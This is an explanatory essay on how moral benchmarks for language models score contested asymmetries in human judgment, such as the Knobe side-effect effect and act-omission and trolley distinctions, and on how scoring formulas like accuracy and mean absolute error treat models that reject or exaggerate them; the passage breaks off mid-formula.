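# How moral benchmarks score language models on contested asymmetries in human judgment

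## Asymmetries in moral judgment and scores for agreement with people

A moral benchmark scores a language model's answers to questions about right and wrong, blame or intention. Many moral benchmarks take their correct answers from people, so a model scores well when it answers as people do. This is largely reasonable when people agree for good reasons. But people also judge some pairs of cases differently because of a feature whose moral relevance philosophers dispute, and a model that does not draw the same distinction loses points.

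A well-known example comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003). Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to judge the chairman of a company in one of two versions of a story. In the first, the vice-president tells the chairman that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment suffers as predicted. The second version is the same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to that. Of the people who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally.

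Knobe thought the result might depend on how people see corporations and environmental damage, so he moved the story to a battlefield and asked another 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking the hill. In the harm version, the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the help version, it moves them out of the line of fire, and they survive. The harmful effect was called intentional by 77% and the helpful one by 30%. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the man in each story deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across both stories, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and these ratings correlated with whether people called the effect intentional (r = 0.53). Philosophers and psychologists now use the terms "side-effect effect" and "Knobe effect" for people's tendency to call a foreseen side effect intentional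 far more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful.

### Why the cases come in pairs

On its own, the 82% answer to the harm story could reflect a dislike of company chairmen or a loose use of the word "intentionally". But the help story has the same chairman, motive, foresight and question, so none of these can easily explain why the answers differ. That leaves the one thing Knobe changed, whether the side effect was bad or good. A *judgment asymmetry* is a difference in people's answers to two cases that differ in only one feature.

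Real pairs only come close to this ideal. Knobe describes his two vignettes as "almost exactly the same", but they differ in a conjunction as well as in the change from harm to help. The vice-president says "but it will also harm" in one and "and it will also help" in the other. The conjunction is unlikely to account for a gap of 59 percentage points, but extra differences like this are a reason to test the same feature in several stories.

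Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did so with 18 pairs. Their 332 volunteers, recruited on the web, rated what each character did or failed to do on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In several of the stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In one, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar, which slows it and saves the five. Each of the others changes one detail of Evan's story.

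Jeff, for instance, does not use a lever that would have kept the man from falling. Participants rated this 0.70 points more permissible than what Evan does. The difference illustrates the *act-omission asymmetry*, in which people judge harm through action as worse than equal harm through inaction.

People generally judge harm used as a means to be worse than the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In one scenario, Dennis pulls a lever that diverts a boxcar onto a side track, which saves five people. The lever also drops a man into the boxcar's path on the side track, but his death does nothing to save the five. In another, Evan uses a man's body to stop the boxcar. Participants rated Dennis's action 0.50 points more permissible than Evan's.

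Frank pushes the man off the footbridge himself, and his rating was 1.07 points lower than Evan's. Cushman and his co-authors treated this as a matter of physical contact. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, later distinguished contact from *personal force*, which is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. They found that personal force affects moral judgment, but that its effect depends entirely on the agent's intention. An asymmetry between personal and impersonal force may therefore appear in one pair of stories but not another, depending on what both stories hold constant.

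In 17 of the 18 pairs, the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction. Its size varied greatly with the story, ranging from 0.26 to 1.69 points for act and omission. People also differed from one another. For Evan and Jeff, the standard deviation of the difference was 2.03 points, almost three times the average difference. Averages can show an asymmetry even when individuals vary widely and some do not draw the distinction at all. In Knobe's experiments, each participant read only one version, so the asymmetry exists only between groups, and no participant gave two answers that could be compared.

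The two most famous trolley cases differ in two ways. In Switch, someone diverts a trolley away from five workers and towards one, whose death is a side effect. In Footbridge, someone pushes a large man in front of the trolley, so the case involves personal force and the death is the means of saving the five. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, also asked about an intermediate case, Loop, where the diverted trolley stops only because it hits a worker on the other track, and nobody pushes anyone. On average across countries, 81% of participants chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in every country.

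None of these results shows whether people are right to draw the distinctions. A *contested asymmetry* is one where informed people dispute whether the feature justifies the difference in judgment. Philosophers have argued for decades about acts and omissions and about means and side effects. Before Knobe's experiment they were already divided over side effects and intention: Alfred Mele held that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, while Michael Bratman allowed that it is sometimes right. (Mele withdrew his view in response to an early version of Knobe's paper.)

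### From people's answers to a score

A benchmark consists of items, reference answers and a scoring rule. Each item is a case with a question about it, and the reference answer is the answer counted as correct. The scoring rule is used to calculate a number from how well the model's answers match the reference answers.

To turn the chairman story into two test items, a designer has to decide what counts as the correct answer to each. One option is the *majority label*, the answer that most respondents gave, which is "intentional" for the harm and "not intentional" for the help. Another is to keep the whole *folk response distribution*, the shares of ordinary respondents who gave each answer. For the harm, 82% answered "intentional" and 18% "not intentional"; for the help, the shares were 23% and 77%. Either reference can yield a *human-likeness score*, which is any number that rises as a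 model's answers get closer to people's.

Majority labels can exaggerate an asymmetry or hide it. They turn the 59-point gap in the chairman story into a complete split between yes and no, and omit the people who disagreed with the majority. In the trolley cases, the averages for Switch, Loop and Footbridge are all above one half, so all three would be labeled "sacrifice" and the reference would not show the 30-point gap between Switch and Footbridge. If the Footbridge average had been two points lower, its label would have flipped, and the reference would have shown Switch and Footbridge as complete opposites.

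A label reflects how a particular group of people answered a particular wording, so it also matters whom the designer asks. Awad and colleagues found large differences between countries in how acceptable people find each sacrifice, and they conclude that culture strongly influences responses to Footbridge. A majority label for that case could easily depend on where the respondents live. The study's participants were volunteers on a popular website, and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men.

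Even annotators within one group disagree somewhat. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports agreement of 0.881 among its human annotators on final labels, or 0.755 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The frontier models in the same study agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.912. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) groups its dilemmas by how much people agreed about them, so that readers can tell a near-unanimous verdict from a split one.

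Sometimes the designers take the human results from published experiments. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt twelve classic studies this way, including Knobe's. Whoever compiles the reference answers can introduce small errors. Knobe published only the total number of participants in each experiment, not the size of each group. *HumanStudy-Bench* lists 39 people per group for the chairman story, which fits the percentages. For the soldiers story it lists 21 per group, but no whole number of people out of 21 comes to 77% or 30%. Groups of 22 and 20 would fit. The error hardly affects any score.

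### Agreement and moral quality

For some purposes, a record of what people said is the right reference. Liu and colleagues want to know whether language models can stand in for human participants in social science experiments. They call the human results "ground truth", which is accurate for their question. A simulated participant pool that failed to show the Knobe effect would be a poor simulation, whatever one thinks of the effect. On Knobe's study, the four models in their wording check averaged 0.968 out of 1 for agreement with the human conclusion, which is a success by the test's standard.

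Other studies use a different question. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, researchers tell the model that it is "an impartial moral evaluator" and ask whether the main actor's behaviour is morally acceptable or unacceptable. The prompt doesn't mention what most people think, so a model that follows it gives a verdict on the case itself. The researchers then compare that verdict with human judgments, and measured alignment falls if the two differ. The comparison is informative, but a reader may well take a low figure for "moral judgment alignment" to mean that the model judges badly, when it only shows that the model's verdicts differ from people's.

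On most everyday cases, models would probably rank the same whether we read their scores as agreement with people or as moral correctness. Someone who sees nothing wrong with gratuitous cruelty, for example, disagrees with nearly everyone and is also mistaken. We can't assume the rankings match on a contested asymmetry, because the dispute is about whether the majority is right.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) uses human annotations as a benchmark "in the absence of the objective ground truth", and lists disagreement between annotators, cognitive bias and subjectivity as problems with using them. Bias seems to us the hardest of these to deal with here. Disagreement is visible in the data, so a designer can report it or drop the items concerned. But a bias that nearly everyone shares produces high agreement, so the usual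 checks on annotation quality will make the item look like a good one.

A benchmark can therefore reward a shared error. Suppose that people who call the harm intentional are letting their disapproval of the chairman influence their judgment of his state of mind. The reference answers then contain that mistake, and a model that also makes it is marked right on both items. A *symmetric model* gives the same answer, or the same probability of an answer, to both cases of a pair. If it answers "not intentional" twice, as Mele's earlier view required, it matches only one of the two majority labels. Knobe himself wrote that ordinary language is no "court of final appeal", and that side effects might turn out to be truly unintentional even if people ordinarily call them intentional.

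There is some evidence that people's first answers can include distinctions they would not defend. Cushman and colleagues showed participants pairs of their own ratings side by side and asked them to justify the difference. For the pairs about physical contact, 13% of the justifications denied any moral difference between the cases. One participant wrote of having been "fooled" because pulling a line seemed more passive than pushing a man. A benchmark built on the original ratings would reward models for making a distinction that these participants rejected when asked to justify it. However, 60% of the justifications for contact pairs named a difference that could account for the ratings.

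The opposite mistake is to punish a sound distinction. A designer who distrusts human judgment may decide that both cases of a pair deserve the same answer and count any difference as bias. If the feature that separates the cases does matter morally, the benchmark penalizes models for correctly responding to it and rewards models that ignore it. This is a serious possibility for acts and omissions and for means and side effects. As Cushman and Young (2011) point out, when ordinary people judge killing as worse than letting die, or harm as a means as worse than harm as a side effect, their judgments are consistent with philosophical principles and legal distinctions. People can often say what they are responding to. In the 2006 study, 81% of the justifications for act-omission pairs named a difference that accounted for the ratings, and only 2% denied that the difference mattered. This doesn't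 prove that the distinction is sound, since people can articulate a mistaken principle and stand by it, but it makes their ratings harder to dismiss as a slip.

Surveying more people would not show a designer which of the two mistakes is the greater danger for a given pair. Awad and colleagues studied 70,000 participants in 42 countries and found the same order of preferences in every country. They read the result as a sign of basic cognitive processes that people everywhere share, but such processes could lead everyone to an error as easily as to an insight.

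## Deciding whether an asymmetry is an error, a competence or an open question

To tell which mistake is more likely for a given pair, a designer has to know why people draw the distinction and whether their reason is good. The first step is therefore to classify each asymmetry, and reference answers come after that. An asymmetry is an *error* if people answer the two cases differently because of something irrelevant to the question. It is a *competence* if the different answers come from correctly applying a concept or a moral principle. It is an *open question*, and so a contested asymmetry, if informed people still disagree about whether it is an error or a competence.

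Psychologists use "competence" for the rules a person follows in applying a concept when nothing interferes, such as tiredness, anger or a wish to help the questioner. Much of the argument over the side-effect effect is about what belongs to the competence and what interferes with it.

### Four explanations of the side-effect effect

The pattern is fairly well established. Knobe (2010), in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, cites studies that found it in Hindi speakers and in four-year-old children. It also appears with expressions other than "intentionally". On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed more that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment than that he "decided" to help it (4.6 against 2.7). They also agreed more that he harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits than that he helped it "in order to" increase profits (4.6 against 3.0).

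One explanation is that blame distorts the judgment. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposed that people react to a harmful event at once and then review the evidence in a way that supports blaming whoever provoked the reaction. They may exaggerate how much control the person had, lower their standard of proof, or look for further facts that count against him. Thomas Nadelhoffer used this model to explain judgments of intentional action, and worried about what it means for juries, who have to decide whether a defendant acted intentionally. For the chairman, the argument runs as follows:

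1. Whether someone did a thing intentionally depends on his state of mind and not on how bad the result was.
2. The chairman's state of mind is the same in both stories.
3. People dislike the chairman who harms the environment much more than the one who helps it, and want to blame him.
4. This wish leads them to read an intention into the harm story that they don't read into the help story.

If all four claims are true, the asymmetry is an error, and the mistake is in the answer to the harm story. Someone who thinks doing something intentionally requires wanting it would mark "not intentional" as correct for both stories. The symmetric model that gives this answer to both would be right both times.

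Mark Alicke and David Rose defended the blame account in a commentary on Knobe's article. Their best evidence is an earlier study by Alicke, in which participants read about a young man who has a car accident while speeding home, either to hide an anniversary present from his parents or to hide a vial of cocaine. Road conditions also contributed to the accident. Participants treated his driving as a much bigger cause than the conditions when he was hiding cocaine, but did the opposite when he was hiding the present. His motive for hurrying didn't affect how the cars collided, so this looks like distortion. But the study tested judgments about causation, and it doesn't show that the same thing happens in the chairman case.

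Several experiments on the chairman case count against the blame account. Young and colleagues gave the stories to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who have very little emotional response, and every patient called the harm intentional. Alicke replied that people can want to justify blame without feeling emotion, which is fair but makes the account harder to test. Keys and Pizarro told participants that the agent was generally a nice or a nasty person. This changed how much they blamed him but had no significant effect on whether they thought he acted intentionally. This result is stronger evidence against the account because it separates blame from the judgment that blame is supposed to distort. However, it was unpublished when Knobe reported it.

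Replications don't help choose between the explanations. According to FORRT's *Bad acts, blameworthy agents, and intentional actions*, an entry in an atlas of replications, Cova and colleagues in 2018 successfully replicated Nadelhoffer's 2006 study. A successful replication shows that people reliably give these answers, which all four explanations predict.

Knobe argues that the asymmetry is a competence, partly by ruling out other explanations. If people's concept of intentional action didn't involve morality, some interfering factor would have to produce the asymmetry, and removing that factor should make the asymmetry disappear. Researchers have tried removing emotion, blame and the conventions of polite conversation, and the asymmetry has persisted each time. Knobe concludes that there is probably no such factor, and that moral considerations are part of the concept itself. He concedes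 that a less obvious factor, or several working together, could still explain the asymmetry.

He also models how such a concept might work, using "in favor" as his example. Suppose people place an agent's attitude *a* on a scale from strongly against an outcome to strongly for it. They compare it with a default *d*, the attitude they would expect anybody to have towards that outcome, and call the agent "in favor" only if *a* − *d* reaches some margin *k*. Morality sets the default. To use illustrative numbers, anyone should be mildly against harming the environment (*d* = −1) and mildly for helping it (*d* = +1). The chairman is indifferent, so *a* = 0 in both stories. The difference is then +1 for harm and −1 for help, so with *k* = 1 he just reaches the threshold in the harm story and falls well short of it in the help story. This fits the ratings for "in favor", which were close to the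 midpoint of the scale for bad outcomes (3.8) and clearly below it for good ones (2.6). Assuming regret moves *a* down towards the default, the model also fits the finding that people tend to call a bad side effect unintentional when the agent deeply regrets it but goes ahead anyway.

On this account, "intentional" for the harm and "not intentional" for the help are both correct, and a model that gives the same answer in both cases misapplies the word. But these labels may not hold for everyone. Knobe cites work by Tannenbaum and colleagues in which participants with different moral views about harming the environment also differed on whether the chairman acted intentionally. The majority label could therefore depend on the sample's moral views, even if everyone used the same concept.

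Joshua Alexander, Ronald Mallon and Jonathan Weinberg raised a more basic difficulty in another commentary. Knobe counts the wish to blame as interference and moral expectations as competence, but he never gives a criterion for telling the two apart. An opponent could accept all his data and still classify moral expectations as interference. Settling the dispute would require knowing what judgments of intention are for, and there is no agreed account of that. So far, they write, the line is "stipulated, not discovered". This makes it hard to determine the correct label from the experiments alone.

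### Rational inference and implied blame

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) argue in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* that people attribute mental states to predict and explain behavior. Norms help with this because they give everyone a reason to comply, so breaking a norm reveals more about a person than following it. A speaker who wears a gown at a graduation ceremony reveals little about herself, but someone who wears one in a café must have a reason of his own. Likewise, the chairman who harms the environment breaks a norm, which shows that he values profit more than the part of the environment he damages. The chairman who helps it reveals no such ranking. *Putting normativity in its proper place* (2010) presents this "rational scientist" view as a third option, which Knobe leaves out when he offers a choice between a moralist and a biased scientist.

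The view predicts that the asymmetry follows the norm, not the goodness of the outcome. To test this, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the side effect the same and changed the norm. In one story, a company's plan has a 25% chance of harming the environment, and the industry standard permits a risk below 5% in one version and below 45% in the other. In another story, the plan turns a product black, which either follows or breaks a color convention. Across all the stories, the 300 participants found it more appropriate to say "intentionally" when the agent broke the norm, and the effect was similar for moral norms and conventions. For the company that risked environmental harm, the difference was not significant at first (5.2 versus 4.8 on a 7-point scale). It was significant in a replication with 431 people, but still only about half a point (4.96 versus 4.42).

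Uttich and Lombrozo's next experiment used superheroes and supervillains. A supervillain's henchman is supposed to do as much evil as he can, so a helpful side effect violates the norms of his role. The usual asymmetry appeared for superheroes but disappeared for henchmen, whose helpful side effects even got slightly higher ratings than their harmful ones. Participants still considered the harm bad themselves, which makes the result hard to explain if their own disapproval drives the answers, but each of the 12 conditions had only eight people. The small differences in the industry stories also suggest that norms account for only part of the original gap, although Uttich and Lombrozo reply that participants probably kept applying the ordinary norm against harming the environment regardless of the industry standard.

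Later evidence is mixed. Papadopoulos (2024) used psychiatric labels to change the norms that participants would apply to an agent, but participants' ratings of intentionality did not change. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe another rational account, by the philosopher Richard Holton, which needs no inference about hidden motives. On Holton's account, a person who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, but a person conforms to a norm intentionally only if guided by it. The chairman knows about both effects, so he intentionally breaks the norm against harm, but his knowledge is not enough to make him intentionally follow the norm in favor of help.

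If either rational account is correct, the majority labels for the chairman stories are right, and a model that gives the same answer to both stories misses a real difference. But the labels would not carry over to every story with a harmful and a helpful version. In a community of supervillains, the right answers might be equal or even reversed, so a designer who labels new stories by how bad the outcome is would get some of them wrong. Uttich and Lombrozo's argument also has a gap. A chairman can rank profit above the environment without wanting the environment harmed, and they say only that the ranking "may" be enough for people to see desire and intent. Someone with a stricter view of intention could accept their account of how people judge and still answer "not intentional" for both stories.

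Fred Adams and Annie Steadman (2004), in *Intentional action in ordinary language*, proposed that people's answers convey blame and are not literal claims about intention. Saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him, so a respondent who blames him ticks "intentionally" because the questionnaire gives her no better way to say so. There is no such pressure in the help story. On this view, the literally correct answer is "not intentional" in both stories. Her answer about the harm is therefore false, but she has made no mistake about the chairman, and the blame she meant to convey could be correct.

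Nichols and Ulatowski (2007) expected to confirm Adams and Steadman's explanation. Participants chose between saying that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment and is responsible, and saying that he didn't do so intentionally but is still responsible. They could now blame him without calling the harm intentional, yet they called it intentional as often as before. Zalla, Machery and Leboyer (2010) found the usual asymmetry in people with Asperger's syndrome, who tend to take questions literally. The explanation also doesn't extend to "in order to", since nobody excuses the chairman by denying that he harmed the environment in order to make money.

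However, *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?* (2010) reports that people rarely see a harmful side effect as intentional once they can choose among several descriptions of the agent's action. It also reports that judgments of intention depend on how much the agent seems to want the outcome, and that blame does not distort them. This suggests that the answer options strongly affect people's judgments. A respondent who thinks the chairman harmed the environment *knowingly* has to pick the closer answer when the only choices are "intentional" and "not intentional".

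The evidence doesn't settle whether the side-effect effect is an error or a competence, but the dispute is mostly about the word "intentionally". People can disagree about it while agreeing on everything the chairman knew, wanted and did, and on how much blame he deserves. The dispute over the asymmetry between acts and omissions is instead about what people are morally permitted to do to one another.

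### Acts and omissions

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, named the tendency to judge harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts "omission bias". In one of their stories, a tennis player hopes that his opponent will eat a dish the opponent is allergic to before their match. In one ending, the player recommends the dish. In the other, the opponent orders it before the player can say anything, and the player keeps quiet. Many participants thought the recommendation was worse. Spranca, Minsk and Baron argue that this is a mistake, because the player's intention and the harm to the opponent are the same in both endings. Harmful acts usually involve more malice than harmful omissions in everyday life, so treating them as worse is a useful rule of thumb, but in their view people also apply it when the malice is equal.

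The argument works only if intentions and consequences are all that matter in such a pair, which defenders of the distinction deny. Philippa Foot (1984), in *Killing and Letting Die*, compares two rescues. In the first, we are driving to save five people from drowning and leave behind one person we could have saved instead. In the second, a person is trapped on the road, and we can reach the five only by driving over him. Most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Foot explains this by arguing that a right not to be interfered with is usually stronger than a right to be helped. Driving over the trapped person starts the sequence of events that kills him, whereas the person we leave behind dies from a danger that was already there.

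Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, tries to explain why rights should have this order. He argues that a person's body and life meaningfully belong to him only if he has a say over what others may do to them, even when others would gain more from using them. If anyone were allowed to kill him whenever that saved more people, his life would in effect be common property. Fiona Woollard (2015), in *Doing and Allowing Harm*, adds that a duty to prevent every harm would threaten this ownership just as much, because it would put a person's body and belongings at the disposal of everyone in need. She thinks a person's body is his own only if morality protects him both from harm by others and from unlimited demands to help them.

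In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, James Rachels (1975) challenged the moral distinction between killing and letting die with a pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concludes that the distinction has no moral weight in itself. Shelly Kagan (1988), who also rejects the distinction, argued in *The Additive Fallacy* that this kind of argument is flawed because a feature can matter in one setting and not in another. Even if the distinction makes no difference in the case of Smith and Jones, it may still make one for Foot's drivers. Benchmark designers should therefore classify pairs of cases rather than whole principles. The tennis story, where the player hopes for the harm in both endings, is a far better candidate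 for an error than the two rescues.

People's moral views can also affect what they count as an act. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) asked about a doctor who disconnects a dying, unconscious homeless man from a respirator. The doctor does the same thing and wants the man to die in both versions, but in one he thinks the man deserves to die with dignity, and in the other he thinks a "bum" is wasting his time. Participants tended to say that the compassionate doctor *allowed* the man's life to end and that the contemptuous one *ended* it. If people sometimes call something an act because they already disapprove of it, the distinction between acts and omissions can't justify their disapproval in those cases. This doesn't affect Foot's or Quinn's arguments, which don't rely on how people use the words. But it gives a benchmark designer reason to describe what the agent physically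 does, and not to rely on words such as "allowed" to establish that an item is about an omission.

### Means, side effects and personal force

The traditional defense of the distinction between means and side effects is the *doctrine of double effect*. It holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end can be permissible when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm. The doctrine can therefore allow the diversion in Switch and still rule out the push in Footbridge. Quinn, in a companion paper to the one on doing and allowing, argues that someone who uses a victim as a means treats him as material for the agent's purposes. Someone harmed as a side effect can't complain of being treated this way, since the agent would have been glad if he had not been there.

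Frances Kamm (2007), in *Intricate Ethics*, keeps much of the distinction but drops the focus on intention. She argues that a bystander who hates the worker on the side track may still turn the trolley, because his state of mind doesn't change what he may do. In her view, what matters is how the harm relates causally to the good. Turning the trolley away removes the threat to the five and also leads to the death of the one, so the harm comes from the good or from something hardly separate from it. On the footbridge, the good comes from the harm, because the man has to be hit before the five are saved. Kamm connects the rule to the status of persons. If nobody may use a person in this way even to save several others, then everyone, including the five, has a higher status than if such killings were allowed.

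Joshua Greene doubts that people's reactions to Footbridge deserve this much respect. He offers a *debunking argument*, which tries to undermine a judgment by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. In *Moral Tribes* (2013), he reports that 31% of participants approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, but 63% approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by operating a switch. The man dies as a means in both cases. The argument then has three steps:

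1. People object more to the push because it involves personal force.
2. Whether the agent uses personal force makes no moral difference in itself.
3. So the extra objection to pushing is no evidence that pushing is worse.

The experiments support only the claim about causes. Selim Berker argued in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that calling a feature morally irrelevant is itself a moral claim, which no psychological finding can establish. Greene supports the claim that personal force is irrelevant by imagining a phone call from a friend on the footbridge who wants advice. Nobody would reply that it depends on whether he would use his hands or a switch. This is an appeal to intuition too, but a persuasive one, because hardly anyone on the other side disputes it. Kamm's principle also treats the push and the trapdoor alike. A defender of the asymmetry would more likely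 say that something else changes along with personal force. Perhaps pushing seems less certain to work, or reflects worse on the character of a person who is able to do it. A designer can test these suggestions by stating in both stories that the plan is certain to succeed and by asking about the action separately from the agent.

The argument is much weaker against the distinction between means and side effects, because Quinn and Kamm give reasons for thinking that this distinction is morally relevant. Greene does have indirect evidence, since personal force affects judgments only when the agent intends the harm. He takes this as a sign that both responses come from an automatic alarm that goes off when a plan includes pushing somebody but fails to register side effects. But an alarm with a crude trigger can still be responding partly to something important. Even if the argument succeeds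 completely, it shows only that push and trapdoor deserve the same verdict, which could be "wrong" or "permissible", so it doesn't give a designer the right answer.

### Effects that almost nobody defends

People's moral judgments also change with the order in which they read the cases. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) reports that people judge a normally acceptable action, such as turning the trolley, more harshly if they have just judged one they find unacceptable, such as pushing the man. The case and the question are the same in either order. No moral theory makes turning the trolley permissible only for people who haven't yet considered the footbridge case, and participants don't give the order as a reason for their judgments. A designer can therefore classify this effect as an error without taking sides in any philosophical debate.

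Even here, classifying the asymmetry as an error doesn't show which of the two answers is mistaken. Reading Footbridge first may also make some people notice a real problem with turning the trolley, in which case they have changed their minds for a reason. But nobody defends an effect of order alone, which would remain after people had considered both cases equally carefully.

### A test for classifying an asymmetry

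Four questions are enough to classify most pairs:

1. **Which feature varies?** If something else changes too, the designer should rewrite the pair before classifying it.
2. **Who defends the feature's relevance, and with what argument?** The defense has to apply to this pair and not merely to the principle in general. If there is none, the asymmetry is probably an error.
3. **Do people endorse the difference when they see both cases?** If they reject it, their first answers misrepresent their own considered view. If they endorse it, the asymmetry isn't a mere slip, though they may still be wrong.
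4. **Is the dispute moral, or is it about the meaning of a word?** A designer can often get around a dispute about a word by defining it in the question or by asking what the agent knew and wanted. A definition won't settle a moral dispute.

The table applies the questions to the four asymmetries. The figures on endorsement come from the justifications that Cushman and colleagues collected.

| Asymmetry | Feature that varies | Who defends its relevance | Endorsement on seeing both cases | Kind of dispute | Classification |
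|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect effect | Whether a foreseen side effect is bad or good | Knobe (part of the concept); Uttich and Lombrozo (evidence about the agent's mind); Holton (breaking versus following a norm) | Unclear; the experiments above collected answers, not justifications | Mainly the meaning of "intentionally" | Open question |
| Act and omission | Whether the agent does the harm or lets it happen | Foot, Quinn, Woollard | Strong: 81% of justifications named a relevant difference | Moral | Open question; probable error in pairs like the tennis story |
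| Means and side effect | Whether the harm serves the good end | Quinn; Kamm in a revised form | Weaker: about a third of justifications named a relevant difference | Moral | Open question |
| Personal force | Whether the agent's own muscles deliver the force | Hardly anyone, as a reason in itself | Divided: 60% named a relevant difference and 13% denied that there was one (pairs about physical contact) | Moral, but one-sided | Probable error if nothing else varies |

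The low figure for means and side effects needs careful interpretation, because many participants could not say what separated their two ratings, and people can fail to state a principle without rejecting it. They follow many rules of grammar that they can't explain. The figure does mean that most of the case for treating this asymmetry as a competence comes from philosophers, not ordinary respondents.

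## What each scoring formula does to a model that rejects an asymmetry

Designers can keep pairs such as the chairman stories in a benchmark even though nobody has settled which answers are right. The scoring formula then determines how much a model is penalized for treating both cases alike or for drawing the distinction too sharply. Several common formulas give little or no penalty for drawing it too sharply.

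Four invented models make the differences visible. Each reads both chairman stories many times and answers "intentional" in a fixed share of its runs:

- The *copy* answers "intentional" 82% of the time for the harm and 23% for the help, exactly like Knobe's participants.
- The *exaggerator* answers "intentional" 100% of the time for the harm and never for the help.
- The *50/50 model* is symmetric and evenly split on both stories.
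- The *23/23 model* is symmetric too, and treats the harm as people treat the help.

All the scores for these models are arithmetic from Knobe's percentages, not published results.

A real model's shares depend partly on how researchers obtain them. In *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues compared models with people on stories from cognitive science experiments. Where they could, they calculated the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no". They asked chat models for a label outright, and they warn against comparing the two kinds of result. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* put each dilemma to a model once for every human judgment of it and counted the answers. With this method, a model that always gives a dilemma the same answer can only have shares of 0% or 100%. On the chairman pair, it must exaggerate the human asymmetry, reject it completely or reverse it.

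### Majority labels

The simplest formula is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the majority label. It was still in use in 2026, when *Agreement Is Not Alignment* applied it to 500 items derived from ETHICS, an older collection of moral scenarios.

If the designer scores each model's most frequent answer, the copy and the exaggerator both get 2 out of 2. A symmetric model can match only one of the two labels, so the 23/23 model gets 1. The 50/50 model has no most frequent answer, but it also gets 1, whichever answer the designer picks for it.

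The designer may instead sample one answer from the model for each story. A symmetric model that says "intentional" with probability *p* is then right about the harm with probability *p* and about the help with probability 1 − *p*. It still averages 1 out of 2 whatever *p* is, though it can get both right by luck. The copy, which reproduces people's disagreement perfectly, averages 0.82 + 0.77 = 1.59, which is lower than the 2 that the exaggerator always gets by leaving that disagreement out.

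Nie and colleagues add a third class. They count a story as "ambiguous" if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, and they classify the model's probabilities in the same way. This would preserve some of the information that a two-way label loses, since Footbridge, with an average of 51%, would be "ambiguous" while Switch, with 81%, would stay a "yes". On the chairman pair, however, the 50/50 model's score falls to 0 out of 2 because both of its probabilities now count as "ambiguous", while the 23/23 model still gets 1.

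The third class can also raise the score of a model that never takes sides. Of the 62 moral stories in *MoCa*, 29 are ambiguous by this definition, so a model that called every story ambiguous would match 47% of them, while the best model tested matched 41.9%. Nie and colleagues call their measure "agreement" rather than "accuracy" to avoid suggesting that a higher figure is necessarily better.

### Distances between shares

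A designer who keeps the full distribution of human responses can measure how far the model's answers are from it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* does this with *mean absolute error*. It takes the size of the difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers on each dilemma, ignoring which share is larger, and averages it over 1,618 dilemmas.

This formula puts a minimum price on symmetry. Let *a* and *b* be people's shares for the two cases, and let *p* be the symmetric model's share for both. The distance from *a* to *b* by way of *p* can't be shorter than the direct distance, which is the triangle inequality:

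|*p* − *a*| + |*p* − *b*| ≥ |*a* − *b*|

The model's average error over the two cases is therefore at least half the human gap. For the chairman pair, this minimum is 0.59 / 2 = 0.295. Any *p* from 0.23 to 0.82 gives this minimum, so the 50/50 model and the 23/23 model tie.

The exaggerator is off by 0.18 on the harm and 0.23 on the help, an average of 0.205, which is closer to people than any symmetric model can get. An exaggerator's average error is half the difference between the human gap and 100 points, while the best symmetric model's is half the gap, so the exaggerator does better only when the gap is larger than 50 points. In Knobe's soldiers story, where the gap is 47 points, the exaggerator's error is 0.265 and the best symmetric model's is 0.235. For Switch and Footbridge, where the gap is 30 points, the errors are 0.35 and 0.15. The formula thus favors symmetric models on small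 asymmetries and exaggerators on large ones, regardless of how well philosophers can defend the distinction.

A symmetric model that always gives the same answer scores worse than one that splits its answers evenly. If a model followed Mele's earlier view and always answered "not intentional", its shares would both be 0%, and its error would be 0.525. The 50/50 model's error is 0.295. A single-answer model can't split its answers, so its best available score on the chairman pair comes from full exaggeration.

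*Mean squared error* squares each difference before averaging, so large misses count for more. A symmetric model now does best halfway between the human shares, at 52.5%, where its error is 0.295² = 0.087. The 50/50 model gets 0.088, but the 23/23 model gets 0.174 because its whole error falls on one story. The exaggerator gets 0.043, about half the lowest error a symmetric model can get.

Exaggeration becomes expensive under *cross-entropy*, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to an answer that people actually gave. For one story, where *a* is the human share of "intentional" and *x* is the model's, the formula is:

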